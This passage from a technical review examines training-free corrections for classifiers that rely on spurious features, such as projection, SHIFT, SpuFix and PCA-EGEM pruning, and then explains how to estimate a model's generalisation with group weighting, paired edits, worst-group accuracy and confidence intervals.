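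| Accuracy on aligned images | Falls to the level of artifact-free images of the same class | Can fall below that level, as it also does with a reversed direction | Stays above that level |
| Accuracy on conflicting images, class by class | Rises to the level of artifact-free images of the same class | May rise in one class and fall in others | Stays below that level |
| Change in the prediction when the same picture gains the artifact | None | Often none, so not decisive | Still moves towards the artifact's class |
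| Heatmap of the artifact direction on unaltered images | Bright on the artifact | Also bright on core features | May miss part of the artifact |
| Amplifying a newly fitted direction in a later layer | Few new errors of the kind the artifact predicts | General errors, so not decisive | Errors of the kind the artifact predicts return |

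## When accuracy rises without retraining

Several research groups report large gains from corrections that leave every learned weight unchanged. The small model suggests that such gains depend on four conditions. The test population must contain enough conflicting examples for the gain on them to outweigh the loss on aligned ones, as given by the break-even formula. The removed direction must carry little core information, because losing that information would cancel the gain. The model must already give core features some weight. Finally, the decision threshold, the score at which the answer switches from one class to the other, must still suit the scores that remain after the removal.

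A model that scores poorly before removal may still use core features. If the small model predicts the sign of c + 3s, it is right on almost all aligned examples and on 2.3 percent of conflicting ones. Its average over the two groups is 51.1 percent, close to chance, but removing s raises it to 84.1 percent.

Average accuracy can hide a badly placed threshold. Suppose the corrected model predicts "mole" when c exceeds 0.4 instead of 0. It then correctly classifies 72.6 percent of moles and 91.9 percent of melanomas. The average of 82.2 percent is only two points below the best possible for c alone, but the accuracy on moles is more than eleven points too low.

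### Projection on five image datasets

The most direct test uses P-ClArC, the projection method that Anders and colleagues said would not improve generalisation. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses it as a baseline for its own retraining method. The paper reports the plain average of the four group accuracies, which gives conflicting examples half of the weight, however rare they are in the data.

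| What the network classifies | Spurious feature | Original | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% |
| Smiling faces (CelebA) | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 65.9% |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | Sex | 72.7% | 74.4% |
| Cancer cells (Camelyon17) | Hospital | 55.3% | 72.1% |
| Growth stage of follicles in rat ovaries | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 76.6% |

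Projection raised average accuracy on all five datasets. The original score for the squares is what a network would get by relying almost entirely on the background, as in the example with 3s. The rise to 78.6 percent means the frozen network also contained some usable evidence about the square. But the retraining method reached 94.5 percent on the same task, so projection left much of that evidence unused.

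The averages do not show how accuracy changed on aligned examples, which matters to anyone whose data resemble the training set. A 10.7-point rise in the group average means that conflicting examples gained 21.4 points more than aligned ones lost. Of the 1,507 follicle images, 272 are conflicting (155 large follicles at the early stage and 117 small ones at the later stage). If we treat the two aligned groups as one and the two conflicting groups as one, accuracy on the dataset's own mixture rises only if aligned images lose less than about six points.

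Bender and colleagues gave all the baselines perfect group labels, so the gains show what projection can do when the spurious feature is labelled correctly. A developer who has to find the feature first should expect smaller gains.

### Switching off sparse features in a classifier of biographies

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested a correction that needs no labels for the spurious feature. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Reweighting the training examples could not have separated gender from profession, because there were no male nurses or female professors to give more weight to.

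The researchers' method, SHIFT, switches off features found by sparse autoencoders. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's answer by multiplying the change in the feature by the score's average gradient at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero. They found 67 features with a substantial estimated effect. For each one, they read the passages of general text in which it was most active and checked which words it made the language model more likely to produce. They judged 55 of these features irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They set all 55 to zero and left the linear classifier unchanged.

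The test set has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The paper reports profession accuracy and "gender accuracy", which is how often the classifier predicts the profession that went with the person's gender in training. We can calculate accuracy on aligned biographies by adding the two figures and subtracting 50, and accuracy on conflicting biographies by subtracting gender accuracy from profession accuracy and adding 50.

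| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Aligned | Conflicting | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 sparse features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| 55 neurons off | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

Removing the spurious feature raised accuracy on conflicting biographies by 60 percentage points and lowered it on aligned ones by about seven. Removal therefore improves overall accuracy in any population with more than about one conflicting biography for every nine aligned ones. On biographies like those in the training set, which are all aligned, accuracy falls from 99.3 to 92.5 percent. A classifier trained on balanced data does no better on aligned biographies, so the lost accuracy seems to have come from the spurious feature itself rather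 than from damage to the rest of the classifier.

The classifier must have given weight to features of the profession, even though gender alone would have been enough in training. This is plausible for a linear classifier, which tends to spread its weight over several predictive features. A network that had learned only gender would have fallen to chance accuracy once gender was removed.

The threshold may no longer fit perfectly after removal. The two conflicting groups had nearly equal accuracies before it, at 24.4 percent and 24.6 percent (the latter by subtraction). Afterwards, one group's accuracy was 76.0 percent and the other's was about 93 percent. This gap could come partly from a general shift towards one profession and partly from traces of gender that affect one group more. Counting how often the classifier predicts "nurse" would help to separate these two causes.

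Marks and colleagues also checked whether relying on human judgement had weakened the result. They ranked the features by their effect on gender accuracy, using labels from the balanced data, and switched off the top 55. Profession accuracy was again 88.5 percent, so choosing features by interpreting them had worked as well as choosing them with labels. (The worst-group accuracy reported for this control is 62.9 percent, which is incompatible with its other two figures if the four groups are equally large.) The researchers could not interpret neurons well enough to judge them, and choosing neurons with the balanced labels gave the much smaller gain shown in the table.

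### How the result holds up in later tests

Later work supports the basic finding. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into a benchmark for autoencoders and found that switching off features improved a biased classifier in both Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. The benchmark edited only layer 19 of Gemma, whereas Marks and colleagues had edited many places in their network. It also replaced the human reader with a language model judge, which filtered the 50 highest-ranked features. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, and the judge found most of the selected features interpretable anyway. But the selection used information about the spurious feature, which the original method had avoided.

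*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) reports a larger gain, from autoencoders specialised for a narrower range of text. Profession accuracy was 90.2 percent, against 88.5 for a general autoencoder, and worst-group accuracy was 88.5 percent, against 76.0. The gain may not come from specialisation alone. The general autoencoder's figures are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained using human judgement to choose features, while the specialised method used gender labels to choose features and tuned their number. The specialised autoencoder's figures are also slightly inconsistent. With a gender accuracy of 53.4 percent and groups of equal size, accuracy on the conflicting groups would average 86.8 percent, so worst-group accuracy couldn't be as high as 88.5.

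*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) runs a version of the biographies experiment in which a sparse linear model ranks the features. It reports that this method needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT. A person still has to identify which features are linked to gender.

SHIFT switched off 55 features, but switching off one at a time can achieve very little. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes suppressing each of eight features in an aircraft classifier, first at the location where the feature was most active and then across the whole image. No prediction changed in either case. The eight features seemed relevant to the classification and were not artifacts, so this was not a failed correction. Still, the result suggests that switching off a single feature that responds to plasters may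 leave most of the plaster's influence in other features.

### Removing one feature's support for one class

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SpuFix, a method for ImageNet classifiers that removes only a spurious feature's positive contribution to a particular class. It is meant for cases such as bird feeders, which several networks classify as hummingbirds even when no hummingbird is present. Some of the paper's examples show a bee on the feeder, and "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

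A class's score is a sum of contributions from the activations in the last hidden layer, each multiplied by its weight. Neuhaus and colleagues applied principal component analysis to these contributions within each class. This finds perpendicular directions along which the images of the class vary most, and lets them write the score as

f = α₁ + α₂ + … + constant,

where each α is one component's contribution. If component 2 represents the feeder, SpuFix subtracts max(α₂, 0) from the hummingbird score. Suppose the score for "hummingbird" is 12, of which the feeder contributes 5, and the score for "bee" is 9. The correction lowers the first score to 7, and the answer becomes "bee". When the feeder component is negative, nothing changes.

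Transferring the correction to another network involves looking for the direction in that network's last layer that varies most closely with α₂ over the training images of hummingbirds. Neither network's weights change.

The effect was measured on Spurious ImageNet, a collection of 75 pictures for each of 100 spurious features. Each picture shows the feature without the class it usually accompanies. The measure is the area under the curve (AUC). For hummingbirds, whose spurious feature is a feeder, this is the chance that the model gives a higher hummingbird probability to a random picture of hummingbirds than to a random picture of only a feeder. Accuracy was not used because many of the pictures contain no ImageNet class and so have no right answer.

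| Network | Mean AUC, original | Mean AUC, SpuFix | ImageNet accuracy, original | ImageNet accuracy, SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50, used to find the features | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| Robust ResNet50 from earlier work | 0.651 | 0.764 | 57.9% | 57.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |

(The robust networks were resistant to small malicious changes in the image, which makes their features easier to visualise.)

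SpuFix therefore reduced reliance on spurious features but did not raise ordinary accuracy in any of these networks. Neuhaus and colleagues consider the small losses in accuracy partly a good sign, because several of the new errors occur on test pictures where the object, such as a hockey puck, is often not visible after cropping. The original network had classified those pictures correctly from the surroundings.

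The choice of test pictures probably inflates the gain for the first network. The pictures were retrieved by ranking them on the same component that SpuFix truncates, and were kept only if at least two of four networks, including the first, misclassified them. Almost any change to a network will improve its score on pictures chosen because it errs on them. Selection can't explain the whole effect, though, because the second robust network gained nearly as much without being involved in the selection, and VOLO-D5 gained 0.025. The gain is small in stronger networks, and broader training did more. A ConvNeXt-L first trained on a much larger set of ImageNet classes scored 0.910 without any correction.

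### Pruning what clean data do not use

All the corrections so far require someone to have found the spurious feature. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, consider a user who receives a trained network and has only a small set of examples without the artifact. Heatmaps of these clean examples would show nothing wrong. They therefore weaken everything in the network that the clean examples do not activate, hoping that this includes the response to the artifact.

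The version that worked best, PCA-EGEM, finds the principal components of a layer's activations on the clean examples and multiplies each component h by

c = E[h²] / (E[h²] + λ),

where E[h²] is the average squared value of the component and λ sets the strength. With λ = 0.1, a component with an average square of 9 keeps 99 percent of its size, while one with an average square of 0.01 keeps only 9 percent. This scaling goes into the network as an extra layer, so it counts as post-hoc removal, although it shrinks many directions instead of cancelling one. If the artifact is present in the "clean" sample, its component has a larger average square and the method partly preserves it.

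Linhardt and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a language model, on film reviews after adding the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to a quarter of the positive ones. They then corrected the model with 2,000 reviews without that sentence.

| Test reviews | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 92.4% | 90.1% |
| With the sentence added to every review | 50.0% | 88.8% |

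The correction lowers accuracy by 2.3 points on unaltered reviews and raises it by 38.8 points on altered ones. Overall accuracy therefore rises if the sentence appears in more than about 6 percent of reviews, and equally often in positive and negative ones. In a population like the training data, accuracy would fall, because every review with the sentence is aligned and the original model classifies nearly all of those correctly.

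On ISIC photographs, pasting a coloured patch onto every test image lowered the accuracy of a VGG16. PCA-EGEM then raised it by more than ten points and kept accuracy on clean images about the same, but the patch still had some influence. On handwritten digits, the original network lost about 30 percent of its accuracy when every digit had a three-pixel mark in the corner. After correction, accuracy was almost the same on marked and clean digits.

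Pruning did not improve accuracy on photographs of mountain bikes with a grey frame added. The frame had only a small effect on the original network, and the damage from pruning was at least as large as the benefit. This matches the break-even calculation for weak reliance. Linhardt and colleagues conclude that refinement doesn't help in every case, and that users should first decide how much clean accuracy they are willing to lose.

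They also corrected a network that detects blond hair in CelebA, without choosing a particular artifact to remove. The original network had treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair. After correction, it recognised more of the blond men and more of the blond people wearing neckties, while its recall over the whole test set hardly changed. But it recognised fewer blond people in hats or in blurred pictures. The hair in those pictures is partly hidden or unclear, so the original network had relied on weaker cues, which the pruning removed.

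### Models trained without labels

Many classifiers use features from a large network that somebody else trained without class labels. An artifact in those features can affect every classifier built on them, so correcting the shared network once may be more efficient than correcting each classifier. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues tried this in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

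One of their models is CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions and responds strongly to writing in pictures. They used its features to distinguish eight kinds of truck. Adding the logo found on some garbage trucks to every test picture lowered accuracy from 85.0 to 80.5 percent. They then removed the feature maps that responded most to text in an early layer. Accuracy was then 85.0 percent with the logo and 85.2 percent without it. The reported accuracies are all consistent with a test set of 400 pictures. If that was its size, the logo reduced the number of correct answers by 18, the correction raised it by 18, and the improvement on unaltered pictures was one more correct answer.

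It isn't certain that this was achieved without training. Kauffmann and colleagues say their approach leaves the downstream learning, such as training a classifier, untouched. That could mean they kept the old classifier or trained a new one in the usual way on the pruned features. Only keeping the old classifier would be post-hoc removal. They also found that a chest X-ray classifier relied on text annotations and that several networks responded to people in pictures of fish, but they don't report accuracy after correction for either.

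Their other example is a detector of manufacturing defects, which compares a product photograph with stored photographs of defect-free products and reports a defect if the distance to the nearest ones is large. Much of this distance came from fine-grained detail unrelated to defects. When the researchers switched to a better method of resizing images, which smooths out such detail, all distances shrank. The detector then missed 26 percent of defects instead of 4 percent, and its F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Blurring the input raised the score to 0.94 with the old resizing method and 0.93 with the new one.

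This failure was mainly due to the threshold. The defects were still visible, but their scores had fallen below it. A blur also shrinks the distances, so the detector could hardly have scored 0.94 unless its threshold suited blurred images, and presumably the stored photographs were blurred too. Changing both is close to refitting a very simple model. The small gain under the old resizing is still informative, because it means that the fine detail was noise for this detector and removing it did no harm.

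CLIP can also classify images without a trained classifier. It turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, does the same for a sentence describing each class, and chooses the class whose embedding has the largest product with the image's. Here a direction v can come from language alone, for example from the difference between the embeddings of "a photo taken on land" and "a photo taken on water". Projecting v out of the class sentences has the same effect as projecting it out of the images, since

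(t − v v′t)·x = t·(x − v v′x)

for a sentence embedding t and an image embedding x. The correction therefore needs no labelled images and only has to be made once for each class.

The conditions for a gain are the same as before. A direction fitted from sentences may not match the change that a water background causes in image embeddings. A developer can test this with matched pairs. Projection is also likely to remove useful class information when a class name is related to the artifact. The embedding of "a photo of a waterbird" probably lies partly along the water direction because of the word's meaning, and projection would remove that part along with the background.

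### Supervision in methods called training-free

A method can leave all of a model's weights unchanged and still depend on a lot of information about the spurious feature. The table lists what people supplied in the experiments above and what determined the strength of the removal.

| Correction | Information supplied | Strength of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Projection (Bender and colleagues) | Perfect labels for class and spurious feature | Complete along the fitted direction |
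| SHIFT (Marks and colleagues) | Class labels and a judgement on each of 67 features | All features judged irrelevant |
| SHIFT with specialised autoencoders (*Decoding Dark Matter*) | Class and gender labels on balanced data | Between 1 and 200 features, tuned on a development set |
| SpuFix (Neuhaus and colleagues) | Class labels and about 13 hours of inspection | All positive contributions of the component |
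| PCA-EGEM (Linhardt and colleagues) | Labelled examples free of the artifact | Strongest pruning that costs at most 5 percent of clean accuracy |

The 13 hours for SpuFix covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes, at about 45 seconds per class, and other ImageNet classifiers can reuse the result. SHIFT's 67 judgements apply to one classifier. Both seem like little work compared with labelling a spurious feature throughout a dataset, though SHIFT also needs autoencoders, which take a lot of computation to train.

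PCA-EGEM appears to need the least knowledge, since its strength depends only on clean accuracy. Yet in the ISIC experiment the researchers removed the contaminated images by hand, which required knowing what the patches looked like. Their rule of thumb, an allowance of 1 to 5 percent, comes from these same experiments, in which they could see each allowance's effect on poisoned accuracy. They report that the method did well over a wide range of allowances, so the results probably don't depend on a lucky choice, but a user with a different artifact still has no direct way to check.

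Tuning the strength of the removal on the test population can raise accuracy for reasons that have little to do with removing the artifact. Suppose a developer can subtract any multiple of s from the small model's score and picks the multiple that does best where only 10 percent of examples are aligned. The resulting weight on s is the −1.10 calculated earlier, which gives accuracy nine points higher than removing s altogether. But a plaster now counts as evidence of melanoma instead of having no effect, and accuracy is about 49 percent where 95 percent of examples are aligned.

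Chance can also inflate the measured accuracy when the setting is chosen on the test images. With 100 conflicting test images and a true accuracy of 80 percent, the measured accuracy typically varies by four points. If somebody tried 200 equally good settings and their errors were independent, the best would score about 11 points too high. In a real search, neighbouring settings give similar answers, so the exaggeration is smaller. It is still largest in small groups, and conflicting groups are usually small. Choosing the setting on separate development images avoids this exaggeration, but the method still needs supervision because somebody has to collect and label conflicting examples for the development set.

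### Which gains contradict the original claim

The results of Bender and colleagues contradict the claim by Anders and colleagues if generalisation means accuracy on a population where the artifact no longer predicts the label. Bender and colleagues used the method the claim was about and found gains on all five datasets. SHIFT gives similar evidence for another form of removal. Its test set contains biographies of real male nurses and female professors, and a profession classifier would certainly have to classify such people in practice.

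The gains on film reviews, truck pictures and ISIC photographs show only that the artifact misleads the model less. The experimenters inserted the artifact into examples that the model could already classify, and the correction brought accuracy back towards its earlier level. The same is true of the gains that Bareeva and colleagues found on skin photographs with a pasted reflection. These results do not show how often the artifact will mislead the model in use, and an artifact in every test image is an extreme case. SpuFix also provides evidence of reduced reliance, but it reports AUC rather than accuracy.

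None of these experiments shows a frozen model learning to use a new core feature. With gender removed, the biography classifier correctly classified 84.5 percent of the conflicting examples, compared with 93.6 percent for one trained on balanced data. Some of that gap may be due to remaining traces of gender or a misplaced threshold. Closing the rest would require different weights on the evidence about a person's profession.

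## Estimating generalisation fairly for a model with a known artifact

Accuracy measured after removal is the accuracy of the corrected model. It measures how well the original has learned the core features, but it does not predict the original's accuracy if a clinic keeps using it. In the two-feature model of moles and melanomas, the corrected version scores 84.1 percent in every population. The original scores 73.9 percent where plasters no longer predict the diagnosis, 50.0 percent on conflicting examples, and 95.3 percent where 95 percent of examples are aligned. Quoting 84.1 percent for the original would overstate its accuracy by about ten points in the first case and understate it by about eleven in the last.

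Fraunhofer HHI presents compensation for an artifact as a way to estimate more accurately how well a predictor generalises. This is plainly right if the corrected predictor is the one that will be used. For the original predictor, it holds only in populations where the artifact never occurs, because an ideal removal would change nothing there. In the small model, these are the lesions with s = 0, on which both predictors score 84.1 percent.

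Anyone reporting an estimate therefore has to state which model and which population it describes. The methods below differ mainly in these two respects.

### Artifact-free images

The simplest method is to score the original model on the test images that do not contain the artifact. This requires a label or detector for the artifact, but no edits to the network. The score estimates the original model's accuracy in a clinic whose photographs never include plasters. For any other clinic, it indicates how well the model uses the core features, not how accurate it will be.

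The invented skin classifier was right about 466 of the 540 lesions without a plaster, or 86.3 percent. It was right about 90 percent of the benign lesions and 70 percent of the malignant ones, which make up 18.5 percent of these images but only 11 percent of the full test set. Weighting each diagnosis by its share of the full set gives 0.89 × 90 + 0.11 × 70 = 87.8 percent. An ideal removal would give the corrected model the same score on all 1,000 images. So where artifact-free images are plentiful, testing on them and reweighting the results gives the same estimate of generalisation as removal, without the risk of damaging other features.

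The estimate can still be biased. If doctors put plasters mainly beside large lesions, the lesions without one will be smaller and perhaps harder to judge. Plasters that the detector misses raise the estimate, because most of them are in aligned images. If the detector missed a tenth of the plasters in the invented test set, the score on the supposedly artifact-free images would rise from 86.3 to about 87.2 percent. If the network treats a missing plaster as mild evidence of cancer, the artifact still affects its answers on these images. The method cannot be used for features with no neutral state, such as backgrounds.

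### Weighting the groups for a stated population

To forecast the original model's accuracy in a particular place, a developer can measure it in each group and weight the groups by their shares in that place:

A = q₁ × k₁/n₁ + q₂ × k₂/n₂ + …

Here nᵢ is the number of test images in group i, kᵢ is the number that the model classifies correctly, and qᵢ is the group's share of the population of interest. The method needs labels for both the diagnosis and the artifact, an estimate of each qᵢ, and test images from every group. It assumes that images within a group look the same in the test set and the population of interest.

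In a clinic where 11 percent of lesions are malignant and half of all lesions have a plaster, regardless of diagnosis, the invented classifier's expected accuracy is 0.445 × 100 + 0.445 × 90 + 0.055 × 70 + 0.055 × 20 = 89.5 percent. If every lesion there had a plaster beside it, accuracy would be 0.89 × 100 + 0.11 × 20 = 91.2 percent, close to the 91.8 percent on the original test set, but the classifier would find only one cancer in five. A forecast for a medical model should therefore give accuracy separately for each diagnosis.

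Researchers often publish average accuracies without stating the weights, which can matter a great deal. Wang and Lu tested classifiers on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which the background and a second object are both correlated with the type of car. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 94.7 percent and a worst-group accuracy of 47.7 percent. Two types of car, two backgrounds and two kinds of object make eight groups. If all eight had equal weight, the other seven would need an average accuracy of 101.4 percent, so the published average must favour the easier groups, presumably because it follows the proportions of the training data. Bender and colleagues, by contrast, gave their four groups equal weight, so the two kinds of average should not be compared.

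Weighting cannot make up for a group that is missing from the test set. Suppose the invented test set, like the ISIC photographs, had no melanomas with a plaster, and the developer wanted a forecast for the clinic where half of the lesions have a plaster beside them. The missing group makes up 5.5 percent of that clinic's patients, so overall accuracy could fall anywhere within a 5.5-point range. The model could find anywhere from 35 to 85 percent of the melanomas.

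### The worst group

Worst-group accuracy can be reported without estimating how common each group is in the target population. If the accuracy within each group stays the same there, the model's overall accuracy cannot fall below that of the worst group, whatever the mix of groups. Worst-group accuracy usually underestimates overall accuracy, because few populations consist only of the worst group.

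Chance lowers the measured worst-group accuracy further. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80 percent in each of four groups, with 50 test images per group. Each measured accuracy will typically be nearly six points too high or too low, and the lowest of the four will average about 74 percent. A developer can avoid this bias by using half of the images to find the worst group and the other half to measure its accuracy, but this widens the confidence interval.

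Overestimating the worst group's accuracy is more dangerous than underestimating it. The reported minimum can be too high when a group is absent from the test set, because it covers only the groups that remain. It is also too high when the model relies on an artifact nobody has labelled, because the images it misclassifies are then spread over groups whose accuracy looks satisfactory.

### Pairs of images that differ only in the artifact

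Adding the artifact to a picture or removing it, while keeping the lesion the same, shows how much the artifact changes the original model's answers. The edits need to be convincing. The method directly measures only this effect, but a developer can turn it into a forecast by weighting the edited images in the same way as natural groups.

Pairing is most useful for small effects. Suppose that adding a plaster to 1,000 pictures turns 3 percent of the answers from right to wrong and 1 percent from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by two points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.2 points either way. Two separate sets of 1,000 pictures, one with plasters and one without, would give an interval of about 3.2 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a two-point loss from zero.

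Editing can also supply the conflicting examples that natural data lack. Suppose a developer can produce two versions of each of 1,000 lesions in the small model, one with s aligned and one with s conflicting. The original model classifies half of the lesions correctly in both versions and another 47.7 percent only in the aligned version. Its average accuracy is 73.9 percent, with an interval of only 1.7 points either way.

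That precision helps only if the inserted artifact affects the model as a real one does. If a pasted plaster has half the influence of a real plaster, the model scores 93.3 percent on the aligned versions and 69.1 percent on the conflicting ones. The average is 81.2 percent, seven points too high, and the narrow interval excludes the true value. A developer with even a few natural conflicting images can check for this by comparing the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the pasted ones.

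Removing an artifact carries the opposite risk, because the edit can damage the rest of the picture, as it seemed to do on Waterbirds. Wang and Lu found the same pattern on UrbanCars, where editing raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7 to 63.8 percent but lowered accuracy on aligned pictures from 98.3 to 90.7 percent. Their trained module scored 96.5 percent on aligned pictures.

The choice of pairs also affects the estimate. To study how a feature's influence spreads through the layers, Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which removing the feature lowered the predicted class's score by at least a set amount. This suits their purpose, but the average effect in these pairs would overstate the average effect over all images.

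### Swapped backgrounds in ImageNet

Evaluators can separate the damage done by editing from the influence of the feature by including an edit that keeps the feature consistent with the correct label. *Noise or Signal* (2020) does this with ImageNet-9, a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad classes. Its test images keep the foreground object but change the background. In Mixed-Same, the new background comes from another image of the same class, so every example is still aligned. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from a random class, which breaks the link between background and label. In Mixed-Next, it always comes from a wrong class, so every example is conflicting.

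Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand both involve cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them measures reliance on the background. This difference was 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet-9. *OAMixer* (2022) reports results on the same kinds of image for DeiT-T, a small vision transformer, with and without an added layer that accounts for objects.

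| Test images | DeiT-T | With the added layer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 70.62% | 79.26% |
| Mixed-Same | 63.31% | 70.94% |
| Mixed-Rand | 39.56% | 47.38% |
| Difference between the two mixed versions | 23.75 points | 23.56 points |
| Background only | 35.48% | 33.63% |

DeiT-T's accuracy is 31 points lower on Mixed-Rand than on the unedited images, but backgrounds may not account for the whole drop. Seven of those points are already lost on Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the class. Part of that seven-point loss may come from cut edges and mismatched lighting, and part from backgrounds that are less typical of their class than the originals.

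The second column shows why accuracy on swapped backgrounds doesn't measure reliance. The added layer raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by nearly eight points but hardly changed the difference between the mixed versions. The improved network recognises more objects but still loses almost as much accuracy when the background is misleading. The Mixed-Rand score is useful for predicting how often the network will be right on unusual backgrounds, but checking whether a correction has worked requires the difference.

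Ranking two models by their accuracy on unedited test images can also put them in the wrong order. *Noise or Signal* compares a network trained on unedited images with one trained on Mixed-Rand. The second is less accurate on unedited images, but it is 17.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Rand and 22.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Next.

*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) uses these images to test 24 off-the-shelf classifiers and 48 trained on ImageNet-9 on matched versions of 4,050 foreground objects. It records the probability each classifier gives the true class, rather than whether its answer is right. This reveals influences too weak to change the answer, but the average probability is not an estimate of accuracy. With 4,050 images in each version, sampling error in a difference such as DeiT-T's is about two points or less, so damage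 from editing the images is the more serious source of uncertainty.

### Poisoned test sets

A poisoned test set measures the original model's accuracy when every image contains the artifact. As with the paired images, the artifact must be inserted realistically. The overall accuracy combines images from the artifact's own class, where the artifact points to the right answer, with images from other classes, where it points to a wrong one. If 90 percent of the test lesions in the small model were moles and every lesion had a plaster, the original would score about 93 percent while missing half of the melanomas. Accuracy on a poisoned set is hard to interpret unless the developer reports each class separately.

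A developer can use results from a test set with a plaster beside every lesion to forecast accuracy when plasters are less common. If the artifact will appear in a share p of images, independently of the label, expected accuracy is (1 − p) times the clean accuracy plus p times the poisoned accuracy. For example, Linhardt and colleagues tested models on film reviews with an added sentence as the artifact. If that sentence appeared in one review in ten, the accuracies they measured imply that the original model would score about 88.2 percent and the corrected one about 90.0 percent.

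This calculation is only as reliable as the inserted artifact, so it should not use activations poisoned by adding the same direction that the correction removes.

### Test sets from elsewhere

An external test set contains labelled examples from another hospital or another source. Testing the original model on it comes closest to a direct forecast of generalisation, because the images are real and come from outside the training data. However, an external test set is expensive to obtain, and the result applies only to places like the one that supplied the examples.

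A model's score at a second hospital reflects every difference between that hospital and the one that supplied the training data. The second hospital may have other cameras, older patients or stricter rules for labelling an image malignant, so the artifact is not necessarily the cause of a fall in accuracy. A model that relies on plasters may also keep its accuracy if the second hospital uses them in the same way as the first. If a pneumonia classifier has learned the markers of two hospitals, the marker on a third hospital's X-rays may be new to it, and the marker's effect on the answer is then hard to predict.

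Group accuracies from the original test set can help separate these causes. Suppose the small model is tested at a clinic where 70 percent of examples are aligned. Its expected accuracy there, based on the group accuracies, is 0.7 × 97.7 + 0.3 × 50.0 = 83.4 percent. If it actually scores 78 percent, its accuracy has fallen 17.3 points from the 95.3 percent measured on the original test set. The weaker link between plaster and diagnosis accounts for 11.9 of those points, leaving 5.4 for everything else. With 500 images from the clinic and only 50 conflicting images in the original test set, the margin of error on that 5.4 is about 5.6 points, so it could be due to chance.

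Testing on several external sites is better than testing on one, because the developer can see how much the results vary. Yang and colleagues, for example, used five outside collections of chest X-rays. A developer who uses external results to choose between models needs another site for the final estimate, because the chosen model's good score will be partly due to chance.

### What the score after removal adds

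Using accuracy after removal to diagnose the original model requires a verified artifact direction. If the removal also damages useful features, the measured accuracy is usually too low. Incomplete removal leaves it too close to the original model's score on the same images, which on an ordinary test set means too high. More test images would not reduce either error.

The class-by-class comparison with artifact-free images can expose such errors, but not conclusively. If the corrected skin classifier scores 50 percent on malignant lesions with a plaster and 70 percent on those without one, either the lesions with a plaster are harder to classify or the removal has gone wrong. Testing the original model on the same lesions with the plaster edited out would help distinguish between these explanations.

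Removal helps more when artifact-free images are scarce or do not exist, as when the artifact is the background. But in those cases the developer also cannot run the most useful check and has to rely on paired images. Even an unbiased score after removal is a poor guide to how accurate a retrained model would be.

### How much fifty conflicting examples can show

Most of the intervals in this section use the normal approximation, which gives a group accuracy p measured on n images a 95 percent interval of p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a weighted average of groups, the developer multiplies each group's p(1 − p)/n by the square of its weight, adds the results, and multiplies the square root of the sum by 1.96 to get the margin on either side.

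Suppose the small model's test set has 1,000 examples, 50 of which conflict. The original model's accuracy is 50.0 percent on the conflicting examples, with an interval of ±13.9 points, and 97.7 percent (±0.9) on the 950 aligned examples. Weighting the two groups equally gives 73.9 percent (±6.9), and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 50 conflicting examples. The corrected model scores 84.1 percent (±2.3) on the whole set.

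The last estimate is the most precise, but it concerns a different model. Its precision also depends on the corrected model being equally accurate on aligned and conflicting examples, which is true in the small model but still needs testing in practice. If the developer measures the corrected model separately in each group and weights the groups equally, the interval widens to 5.2 points either way.

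Choosing the test images deliberately improves precision more than enlarging the test set at random. A developer sampling at random from the same source would have to label about 7,700 images to get the 385 or so conflicting examples needed to estimate accuracy on them to within five points. A test set of 500 aligned and 500 conflicting examples would estimate the original model's equally weighted accuracy to within 2.3 points, which is as precise as the corrected model's score.

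The approximation is inaccurate for very small groups. The invented classifier was right about two of ten malignant lesions with a plaster. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative for small samples, runs from 6 to 51 percent, so reporting "20 percent worst-group accuracy" alone would imply far more precision than ten images can give. The interval should be wider still if several photographs show the same lesion, because they provide less information than photographs of different lesions. These calculations do not account for unrealistic insertions or a biased choice of images.

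### Reporting the original and corrected models together

The table gives the expected results for the small model on the test set with 50 conflicting examples. Differences are in percentage points and come from unrounded figures.

| Population or group | Original | Corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
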